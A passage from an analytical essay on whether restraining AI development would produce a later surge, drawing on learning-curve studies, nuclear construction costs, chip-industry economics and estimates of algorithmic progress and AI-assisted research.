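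Statistical estimates can also suggest forgetting where there may be little. At the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied, the estimates implied forgetting of 3 to 7% a week. But a model with forgetting fitted the data hardly any better than one with a simple time trend, and from its first day a newly hired second shift made no more defects than the first shift. The cost of building Ford's wartime armored car also kept falling after output dropped.

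Benkard doubts that forgetting matters in every industry. When he wrote, researchers had documented it only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, where the work depends heavily on labor and many workers leave. In industries that rely more on equipment, such as semiconductors, firms learn mainly when engineers make small adjustments to the process. A firm can record those adjustments more easily than a fitter's skill, so the rates of forgetting measured in aircraft production probably overstate the rates in chip factories.

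### Nuclear power

American reactor builders had a far longer interruption than Lockheed. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, reports that nobody began building a reactor in the United States between 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, and 2009. If forgetting is as fast as Benkard estimated, the industry should have lost almost all of its construction experience.

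Reactor costs fell for part of the 1960s, then began rising steeply well before this gap. Van Doren, in *Nuclear Power*, reviews a study of 107 American plants from 1967 to 1978, whose cost more than doubled with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity. On a typical learning curve, each doubling would have lowered the cost by a fifth. Builders were gaining experience throughout this period, so forgetting cannot be the main reason for the increase.

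New safety rules, which many people blame for the rising cost of nuclear plants, were only one of several causes, according to *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), the study Van Doren reviews. Workers also installed less and less concrete, steel and other material per hour on site. Later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first one, a surprising result that MIT News highlights. The causes are hard to separate because a new rule can leave a crew idle while engineers revise the drawings, and the delay then looks like low productivity.

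After Three Mile Island, costs and construction times rose sharply for plants already under construction. Their builders are unlikely to have lost their skills so quickly, so new requirements and delays are a better explanation. But regulation did not make every plant expensive. Florida's St. Lucie-2, which was under construction at the time of the accident, took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, which was fairly competitive for a large power plant.

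Two reactors built after the gap, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, came into service about seven years late and cost more than twice their original budget. By the time they were built, the United States had lost many of its specialized suppliers and experienced crews. But Vogtle also used a design that no American company had built before, so it is unclear how much of the delay and extra cost came from the long break.

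Countries that kept building had mixed results. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that construction costs in China had halved, which they attribute to standard designs and an effort to develop domestic suppliers. Costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s, and nearly doubled in France, which built reactors steadily for much of that time. Regular orders may help bring costs down, but the French experience suggests they are not enough.

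Researchers dispute even the basic cost record. Lovering, Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. In South Korea, where one utility designs, builds and owns all the reactors, costs fell continuously. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accuse Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus of choosing data selectively and object that their figures leave out interest. At a rate of 7%, with spending spread evenly over construction, interest adds about 24% to the cost of a plant that takes six years to build and about 57% to one that takes twelve. Leaving out interest therefore hides much of the cost of delay, including delay caused by regulation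 or inexperienced crews.

The American record is thus weak evidence for forgetting and better evidence that rules and poor management can outweigh the gains from learning, even while an industry is growing.

### The search for rebounds

If inputs keep improving while a technology is restrained, some technology in the past should have advanced rapidly when a restraint ended. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for such cases in 21 case studies of sudden progress and a database with 135 entries on the cost and output of technologies, several hundred graphs in all. He searched for a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, then rapid growth back to the trend because the inputs had improved in the meantime. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

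The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other uses, and apart from a new record in 1947 it did not really resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and the engines became widely available to private buyers after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record for the first time in 1963. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, almost reaching the prewar trend, before progress paused again.

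A graph of progress in optical cables shows the pattern of a pause and a full catch-up, but no outside force caused the pause. Engineers needed three improvements at once to reach the next generation, so it arrived late and brought a bigger gain. Particle accelerators stalled for similar reasons whenever an old design neared its limits.

American Prohibition (1920 to 1933) might show whether production costs fall suddenly when a ban ends, because industry in general improved during those years and other countries kept making alcohol, but Heninger could not find comparable costs from before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

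A commenter on Heninger's work later proposed the US Navy between the world wars as a case. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and American naval tonnage then grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. A naval historian persuaded Heninger that the tonnage figures were unreliable, some of them by a factor of ten, and argued that the fleet grew so much because the country was at war. The commenter made a better argument, that aircraft kept improving while navies built few ships. When the United States began building aircraft carriers in large numbers, much better planes were ready to fly from them.

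Heninger suggests several reasons why rebounds are rare. Governments seldom lift a restraint completely. American scientists paused experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the pause a year later with strict guidelines, some of which remain. A ban also makes a technology look less promising. Investors leave quickly and skilled people more slowly, but the people take longer to win back. If the restrained technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly too.

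### Whether the pattern applies to AI

Heninger concludes that after a pause AI would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one than surge ahead. This conclusion has less support than the hundreds of graphs suggest, because most of them show technologies that no government or war ever halted. Testing for a rebound requires a halt that was imposed from outside and later ended, and an input that kept improving during it. Very few cases meet both conditions, which may be the main reason rebounds are rare. Land speed records do and the Navy arguably does, and some kind of surge followed in both.

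Nuclear power does not qualify either, although Heninger uses it to support his case. He extends the falling cost trend of 1963 to 1966 to the present and points out that even advocates of deregulation hope for a tenfold fall in reactor costs and do not expect a millionfold one. But four years of falling costs are weak evidence about the next sixty, as Heninger partly concedes, and concrete and steel did not become vastly cheaper while reactors were out of favor. The United States also never lifted most of its nuclear regulation, so nobody has seen what would happen if it did.

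The most serious objection to applying this history to AI comes from the AI Impacts commenter who expects computing power to keep getting cheaper during a pause. The commenter argues that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops when the technology does. AI may depend more on computing power, and chips have other buyers. AI would then resemble the fast car, which got a much better engine because air forces and airlines had paid for it.

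The resemblance is only partial, because record-breaking cars made up a negligible share of the demand for jet engines. The endogenous share of the engine's progress, s, was therefore practically zero, and the halt in record attempts did not slow it. AI, however, is now the main market for the most advanced chips, so a broad restraint on AI would also slow progress in these chips, its most important input.

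The land speed record also took about five years to rise once private buyers could get jet engines. Heninger thinks it took that long because few people cared about the record and the most expensive attempts cost only tens of millions of dollars. AI developers would have far more money and much stronger reasons to hurry. Forgetting could still slow them at first, since a company that had not attempted a very large training run for several years might have the chips and the published research but few people who had ever managed one.

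## Computer chips: how far progress depends on AI demand

AI chips come from a chain of specialized companies. Nvidia designs chips but doesn't manufacture them. Foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan make them with machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands, and companies such as Samsung make the memory that the processors need. Each company funds improvements from current or expected sales, so AI spending can support improvements at every step. But most of these companies also have customers outside AI, and they plan years ahead.

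### From AI spending to better chips

In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion, or about 8% of its revenue. Revenue had risen by 103% over the previous year and operating expenses by 57%. A successful new chip pays for a lot of research. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that Nvidia's newest system brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, more than twice the whole company's operating expenses.

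Nvidia could also keep paying for research after a steep fall in sales. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, reports $8.2 billion in revenue from outside data centers. At Nvidia's overall gross margin of 75%, those sales would leave about $6.1 billion after the cost of the products themselves. This is two-thirds of current operating expenses and slightly more than the total a year earlier. Gaming chips may well earn a lower margin, and no company would willingly give up all its profit. But if a restraint only halved data center revenue, gross profit would still be about five times operating expenses.

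A restraint would therefore slow chip design mainly by changing what Nvidia expects to sell. Like the chemicals firm in the study by Sinclair and colleagues, Nvidia directs its research toward products with large expected sales. Even with plenty of cash, it would have little reason to design a faster AI chip that its customers could not use.

Expected sales matter even more to foundries, because a new chip factory costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). A foundry that builds one and then loses its orders still has to pay for it.

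Much of the progress in chips also comes through new factories and machines. A foundry prints circuits in layers onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into chips. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) explain in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that narrowing the printed lines by 30% roughly doubles the number of transistors in the same area. In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, Pillai attributes progress in microprocessors to firms repeatedly adopting better machines from equipment makers. Employ America, a policy research group, argues that companies can develop new manufacturing processes only if they keep building new production lines.

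If orders fell, foundries would put off buying new machines and chips would improve more slowly. Equipment makers might still finish developing better machines, which would add to the overhang. But foundries could not use them immediately after the restraint ended, because a major factory upgrade takes about two years.

After installing the machines, a foundry has to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 100 chips. Each working chip costs $1,000 if 10 of them work, and about $111 if 90 do. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as much as 90% of output can be faulty when production of a new chip begins, and that this can fall below 10% with experience. Engineers study the results of each production run and adjust the process. For one generation of memory chips in 1982,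 faulty output and other yield problems accounted for about 80% of the manufacturing cost.

### What memory makers learned

Irwin and Klenow studied 32 makers of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, from 1974 to 1992. Their data covered seven generations of chips, from 4K (about 4,000 bits) to 16M (about 16 million bits).

They had no figures for the firms' costs, so they estimated costs from prices and market shares. In their model, each firm chooses its output to maximize its profit, which gives

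cost = price × (1 − market share/1.8)

With a price elasticity of demand of 1.8, the first firm to sell a new generation of chips has a cost of only 44% of the price, because it has the whole market. Cost here means the cost of making one more chip minus the value of what the firm learns by making it. Once ten equal firms share the market, cost is 94% of the price. The price would therefore fall by 53% even if no firm had become better at making the chip. Anyone who estimated an experience curve from prices alone would mistake this fall for learning.

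Allowing for competition, Irwin and Klenow found an average learning rate of about 20%. They also estimated how much firms learned from each other. A firm learned roughly three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by another firm, so its experience was approximately

its own output + 0.3 × the output of all other firms

Firms learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones. Suppose ten firms have each made 10 million chips, which gives each of them experience equivalent to making 37 million. If all ten make another 10 million, each firm's experience doubles and its costs fall by 20%. If one firm stops while the other nine each make another 10 million, its experience still rises to 64 million and its costs fall by 16%. Chip makers in a country that imposed a restraint would therefore lose little of this learning, as long as foreign firms kept producing and knowledge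 kept crossing the border.

Experience and time rise together, which weakens these estimates as it does all learning curves. Irwin and Klenow therefore repeated the analysis with a time trend.

| Generation | Learning rate if time is ignored | Learning rate with time included |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| 16K | 28.7% | 20.1% |
| 16K (5-volt version) | 14.0% | 18.5% |
| 64K | 22.9% | 22.1% |
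| 256K | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| 1M | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| 4M | 18.7% | 31.5% |
| 16M | 16.0% | 6.7% |

The average hardly changes, but the rates for the three newest generations change a lot. For the 1M chip, time would explain nearly all of the fall in cost. Irwin and Klenow also cite a 1992 study by Gruber that found no significant learning in DRAM production after allowing for time and current output. They had no data on firms' research after production began, so some of what they call learning may be research. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the same industry, found smaller learning effects after accounting for firms making several products at once, and found that firms learn fastest when a product is new.

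Under a 1986 trade agreement with the United States, the Japanese government pressed its chip makers to reduce output. Irwin and Klenow estimate that for the 64K and 256K chips, which were already in full production, this pressure had about the same effect as a 25% rise in Japanese firms' costs. They estimate a much smaller effect for the 1M chip, which was just entering production. But they infer costs from prices, so the 25% may reflect a shortage that pushed prices up rather than any loss of skill.

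Experience with one generation of memory chips (DRAM) helped firms little with the next. It clearly helped in only two of seven transitions, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven firms with no DRAM experience successfully entered the market. Each generation lasted only three to five years, so most of what firms learned soon lost its value.

This evidence weakens the reply to the overhang objection. Learning by doing made each generation of memory chip cheaper after its launch, but the move to a chip with four times the capacity depended mostly on something else, such as research or better machines. If AI chips are similar, chip makers would lose little lasting knowledge in a five-year halt in production, because much of what they would have learned would be out of date by the end of it. Their yields on the new generation would start low,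 as they would have without a halt.

### What foundries learn

Goldberg and colleagues studied chips that process data, which are closer to AI chips. They used 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019 in which chip designers reported what they paid foundries for wafers. The data identify each foundry's country but not its company, so the researchers treated each country as a single producer.

The estimated learning rate depends heavily on which experience counts. It is 4% if foundries learn only from their own output of the same technology (chips with the same line width on wafers of the same size), 12% if they also learn from their output of other technologies, and 22% if they learn from foreign foundries as well.

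Countries that adopted a technology late, such as China, started with lower prices than the pioneers, Taiwan and Japan, had charged at first. The latecomers' prices then fell slowly, which would suggest very little learning if they had learned only from their own production. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that the latecomers had already benefited from the pioneers' experience, perhaps through customers and equipment makers that worked with foundries in several countries. The researchers cannot rule out that governments subsidized early production, but they found the same pattern in several countries.

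In the preferred estimate, a foundry learns about seven times as much from its own output of a technology as from the same amount of foreign output. The estimated gain from foreign output also includes the effect of better equipment, so part of it comes from equipment makers' research. A restraint that left that research alone would not stop that part of the gain.

The 22% rate includes some learning that carries over from one technology to another, whereas Irwin and Klenow found that little carries over between generations of memory chips. The two findings may not conflict, because foundries make many technologies at once and memory chips differ from processors. Either way, a phone processor and an AI chip count as the same technology if they have the same line width and are made on the same size of wafer, so a foundry that replaced lost AI orders with phone orders would keep learning.

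Foundries also keep their prices down to gain experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwan's foundries would typically have charged about 9% more if they had ignored the value of future learning. This pricing makes sense only if a foundry expects to sell many more chips of the same kind. If it expected a long restraint on AI, it would have less reason to sell cheaply, and prices could rise before it had lost any experience.

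### More and more researchers

The number of transistors on a chip has kept doubling about every two years because companies and governments kept expanding research, so the progress is less exogenous than its regularity suggests. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

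The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier version of the study, reports that research productivity in the semiconductor industry falls by about 6.8% a year. To maintain the same rate of progress, the industry would need to increase its research effort by about 7% a year. If a restraint held research effort constant, progress would be about a fifth slower after three years and 30% slower after five. The true slowdown would probably be a little smaller, because ideas seem to get harder to find as chips improve rather than as years pass, so slower progress would leave more of the easier ideas for later.

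Research on this scale needs a growing source of money, which supports the reply to the overhang objection. But for most of the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, the money came from outside AI, much of it from buyers of computers, phones and game consoles, who would have bought them even if nobody had been working on neural networks.

### From games to data centers

To draw a moving scene in a video game, a computer has to work out the color of millions of points many times a second. Graphics chips do this by carrying out many simple calculations at once, and neural networks need similar arithmetic. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two Nvidia gaming cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model that helped start the current wave of AI. Gamers had paid for the development of those cards, and a ban on AI research then would hardly have affected Nvidia's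 sales.

By contrast, data centers now account for about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, up from about 90% a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Some other leading AI chips never had a gaming market. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, chips that Google designed for AI, in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power was twice that of the previous quarter's shipments.

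AI has also become a very large buyer of memory. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). By August 2026, Nvidia alone had committed to buying $160 billion worth of memory (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*).

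The 93% share applies to one designer, while the foundries and equipment makers behind it also serve makers of phones, cars and personal computers, so it doesn't show that 93% of progress in AI chips depends on AI demand. If a restraint freed memory capacity, memory makers would find other buyers for at least some of it. IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026 because memory is scarce and expensive, so phone makers would probably buy more if they could. A moderate fall in AI orders might therefore leave memory factories almost as busy as before.

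Still, other buyers want different chips from AI developers. Phone makers, for example, need cheap chips that use little power, while AI developers want very fast processors with a lot of memory close by and fast connections between thousands of chips. If AI demand disappeared, research on smaller transistors would lose some of its funding, but research on the features specific to AI would lose almost all of it. The endogenous share s is therefore likely to be higher for the design of AI chips than for the manufacturing processes behind them.

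### How fast chips are improving

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips (their price-performance) has grown by about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36–66%). Most of the gain came from more powerful chips rather than cheaper ones. After adjusting for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but the GB300 outperforms the P100 by an even larger factor.

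Even if a three-year pause did not slow chips at all, and computing power per dollar kept growing 49% a year, a dollar would buy 3.3 times as much computing power after the pause. The commenter who forecast that the largest training run could jump 32,000-fold after such a pause assumed that a dollar would buy 64 times as much. Replacing 64 with 3.3 and keeping the commenter's other assumptions reduces the jump to about 1,700-fold.

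The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing much faster, by about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 suggests that spending on chips has grown by roughly 68% a year. This is approximate because the two estimates cover slightly different periods, but it shows that supply has grown more because of extra spending than because of better chips. If a restraint held annual spending at its current level without slowing chip progress, the computing power sold each year would grow 3.3-fold over three years, compared with nearly 16-fold on the current trend.

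This is a strong argument that restraint slows at least one input, and it does not depend on any theory of learning. Developers need many chips as well as good ones, and somebody has to buy them. Even if s were zero for chip quality, a restraint that reduced spending would leave a much smaller stock of chips.

Together, the trends in price-performance and in computing power sold give an experience curve with a learning rate of 26%. For the reason Sahal pointed out, the curve can't show how much experience contributes to better chips.

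Price-performance also depends on how much profit chip makers take. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia's products cost about a quarter of their selling price to make. If weaker demand pushed the margin down to 50%, Nvidia's prices would halve. A dollar would then buy twice as much computing power without any technical progress, a gain that would take about 21 months at the recent rate of improvement. A restraint could therefore slow the development of chips and make existing ones cheaper at the same time. Developers who bought cheap chips during a restraint would have more computing power when it ended.

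### What would keep chips improving during a restraint

Much of the work on the next few years' chips has already begun. Nvidia's commitments to buy from its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. The products that Nvidia sold in that quarter cost it about $29 billion, so the commitments would cover more than three years of purchases at the same rate, or less if sales keep growing. Nvidia might be able to delay or renegotiate some of these commitments, but its suppliers would resist, and many will have bought equipment that they cannot easily use for anything else.

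Chips also take years to design. If a pause began when a new chip was nearly ready, Nvidia would save little by abandoning it and would lose the chance to sell it afterwards. A pause of a year or two would therefore mostly affect chips in the earliest stages of design, which would not have reached customers until after the pause. Chips would keep improving during the pause but might improve more slowly a few years later.

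Demand for chips would also continue if developers could still run existing models. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that the world needs all the computing power companies are now building, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more tokens than chatbots. If he is right, a limit on training alone might leave chip makers with as many orders as they can fill. But investors paying for future models might stop funding new data centers even while the existing ones were full.

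Even after Amodei called for slower AI progress in September 2026, industry sources expected global demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising, according to *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (Liu, 2026), an article in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES. Two months later, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, which has an extra week. These sources had an interest in sounding confident, and nobody had limited AI development, so their forecasts are weak evidence of how they would react to a binding rule. But manufacturers keep investing when they expect demand to grow.

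### Huawei's protected market

Restricting the supply of chips can also help a competitor gain experience. American export controls limit what Nvidia can sell in China, and Nvidia's latest forecast assumes no revenue from data center computing there. Chinese AI developers have therefore had to rely more on domestic chips, above all Huawei's. Huawei now faces much less competition from Nvidia at home. Governments have used tariffs to give young industries similar protection while they learn.

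This could matter a lot, because Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a foundry learns far more from its own production than from the same amount of foreign production. Huawei also starts from a small base, so under Wright's law, protected sales could lower its chip costs considerably, even if the same sales would hardly affect the leader's costs.

But export controls can also cut a company off from foreign knowledge and equipment. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think this explains why China has struggled to reach the frontier despite policies similar to those that worked in other Asian countries. A foundry learns from production how to get more working chips out of its machines, but that experience may not be enough to replace machines it cannot buy.

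Huawei is still well behind. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest in the world. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same computation. This comparison does not show whether the controls have slowed Huawei overall, because nobody knows how many chips it would have sold, or how good they would have been, if Chinese developers had been free to buy Nvidia's.

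## AI algorithms: how far progress depends on compute, revenue and users

Algorithms could keep improving during a restraint that left much of the chip industry idle, because a better algorithm, unlike a better chip, needs no factory and can spread as soon as one researcher explains it to another. Researchers usually measure this progress by algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation developers need to reach a given level of capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites an early estimate for image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who found in 2020 that developers could match AlexNet, the 2012 model trained on two gaming graphics cards, with 44 times less computation.

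"Algorithms" is a loose term here for the design of a model, the choice of text it learns from and the way developers train it.

### Measuring the gains

For language models, researchers usually start from a scaling curve, which shows how performance improves with training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how he guesses AI companies use it, with invented numbers. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 operations and newer algorithms. According to the old curve, the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to do as well. Therefore

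efficiency gain = 10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

The company has made as much progress as if it had used ten times the computation with the same algorithms. It used three times as much computation, and better algorithms contributed the remaining factor of 3.3.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (2025), estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, it would improve 216-fold over a three-year pause, while the computing power a dollar buys would improve 3.3-fold over the same period if it kept to its recent rate. If nothing slowed either input, algorithms would account for far more of the overhang than cheaper computing power.

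Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and is adjusted according to how well it does. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage only. OpenAI and Anthropic recently published records of their models' pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

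Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in his post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is a poor guide to how capable the finished model will be. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, gives scores for OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
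|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher, mostly because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but has a lower capability score. METR likewise found that capability scores have not accelerated nearly as much as loss, the measure of error in predicting text.

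Bigger training runs explain only part of the recent progress. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable at the time. Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have contributed more than computation to capability gains in recent years.

### OpenAI's two-year stall

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, suggests that OpenAI's loss may have fallen because delayed research was applied all at once, rather than because AI was speeding up its own development. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. In early 2026 it solved the problem, applied the two years of research together, and then used computing power that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around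 March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

If gw is right, this is a small overhang inside a single company. OpenAI could not make its pretraining runs much larger, but it could still run experiments, hire people and sell its products. Its algorithms kept improving, and it caught up within months. A legal limit on only large pretraining runs would leave a developer in much the same position.

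The timing fits this explanation, but gw does not claim it is definitely true. Later data should help settle the matter. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly as the company uses up the stored improvements. If AI systems caused the acceleration, the fast decline is more likely to continue.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and work on security and alignment in the meantime. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the same training compute would go about 23% further after six weeks. The real gain should be smaller if the researchers who moved to safety work would otherwise have been improving algorithms. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that companies facing a limit on pretraining could use the time to find better ways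 to train. They would also have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some algorithms help a lot in large training runs and hardly at all in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold.

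Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with training compute. After allowing for this, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain. Developers of small models saw much slower progress.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found slow progress in small models. They trained models that paired published designs with public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the computation needed 12-fold and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, these gains made training about 44 times more efficient in six years, less than a doubling each year. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and they did not study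 reinforcement learning.

If gains depend on scale, limiting the size of training runs makes new algorithms less useful while the limit lasts. In Davidson's example, suppose the company had trained its 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 operations, as much as it used in 2025, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the result. The gain would then be 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold.

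But the limit only postpones the rest of the gain. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer limited to the smaller size would gain only 10% from it. When the limit ended, the developer could get the fourfold gain by training a larger model, without further research. Algorithms that depend on scale therefore make progress slower under a limit but faster once it ends.

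This assumes that researchers can recognize a promising algorithm from small experiments. They sometimes can, because a design that will do well at large scale may already improve faster than its rivals as small runs get bigger. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's advantage this way. Faults that appear only in large runs are harder to prepare for. Patel and Han think better designs helped mainly by making more computation usable at all. As models and clusters of chips grew, training became unstable, memory ran out and connections between chips became too slow, and researchers had to remove these obstacles one by one.

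This is a form of learning by doing, and a limit on large runs would stop it. Stein-Perlman also notes, in a post for AI Impacts, that some algorithmic improvements become possible, or worth using, only at larger scales. After a long restraint, developers might therefore have algorithms that are good in theory but need weeks or months to fix faults before a much larger run worked.

It is unclear how much this would slow current progress. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their gains every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. Kaplan thinks research may become productive enough for a developer to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. If so, a limit at that size would barely slow algorithmic progress.

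Very small experiments can also produce useful ideas. In one public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight chips. One contribution was Muon, a method of adjusting the model during training, which developers later used to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. By April 2026, AI agents had made four recent contributions. A restraint on large developers would not restrict this kind of research.

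### AI systems as researchers

The most important feedback loop may now be the use of AI to improve AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of it so far. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

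According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration in AI progress, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if they include other companies' models. Outsiders cannot properly check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

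Unreleased models make it much harder to argue that the speed of AI progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise changed little. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could conclude this.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI assistance caused the faster progress in Anthropic's models in late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of about 90% to April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason through reinforcement learning. AI agents were too weak then to be a plausible cause. According to nostalgebraist, that acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's later acceleration was of a similar size. Each company's progress sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have adopted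 large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

This is a serious alternative explanation for the start of Anthropic's acceleration, and METR also thinks that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. It is harder to judge for later months, because the material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for crediting AI.

By contrast, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 article in Decrypt, reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

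The two findings may both be right. AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up research much, because researchers also have to choose ideas, wait for experiments and interpret the results. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the researcher gets only about 1.8 times as much work done. Anthropic may also have organized more of its research around AI agents. In late November, however, senior DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. The October report may already have been out of date, or he may have been speaking more loosely.

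If AI assistance accounts for much of the progress, algorithmic progress depends more on AI itself than it did a few years ago. Pausing the use of AI for research would end that assistance at once, but if only the training of new models were paused, researchers could keep using the models they had.

### Experiments or researchers

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumed that the compute used for these experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. More recent work tries to account for researchers' contribution as well.

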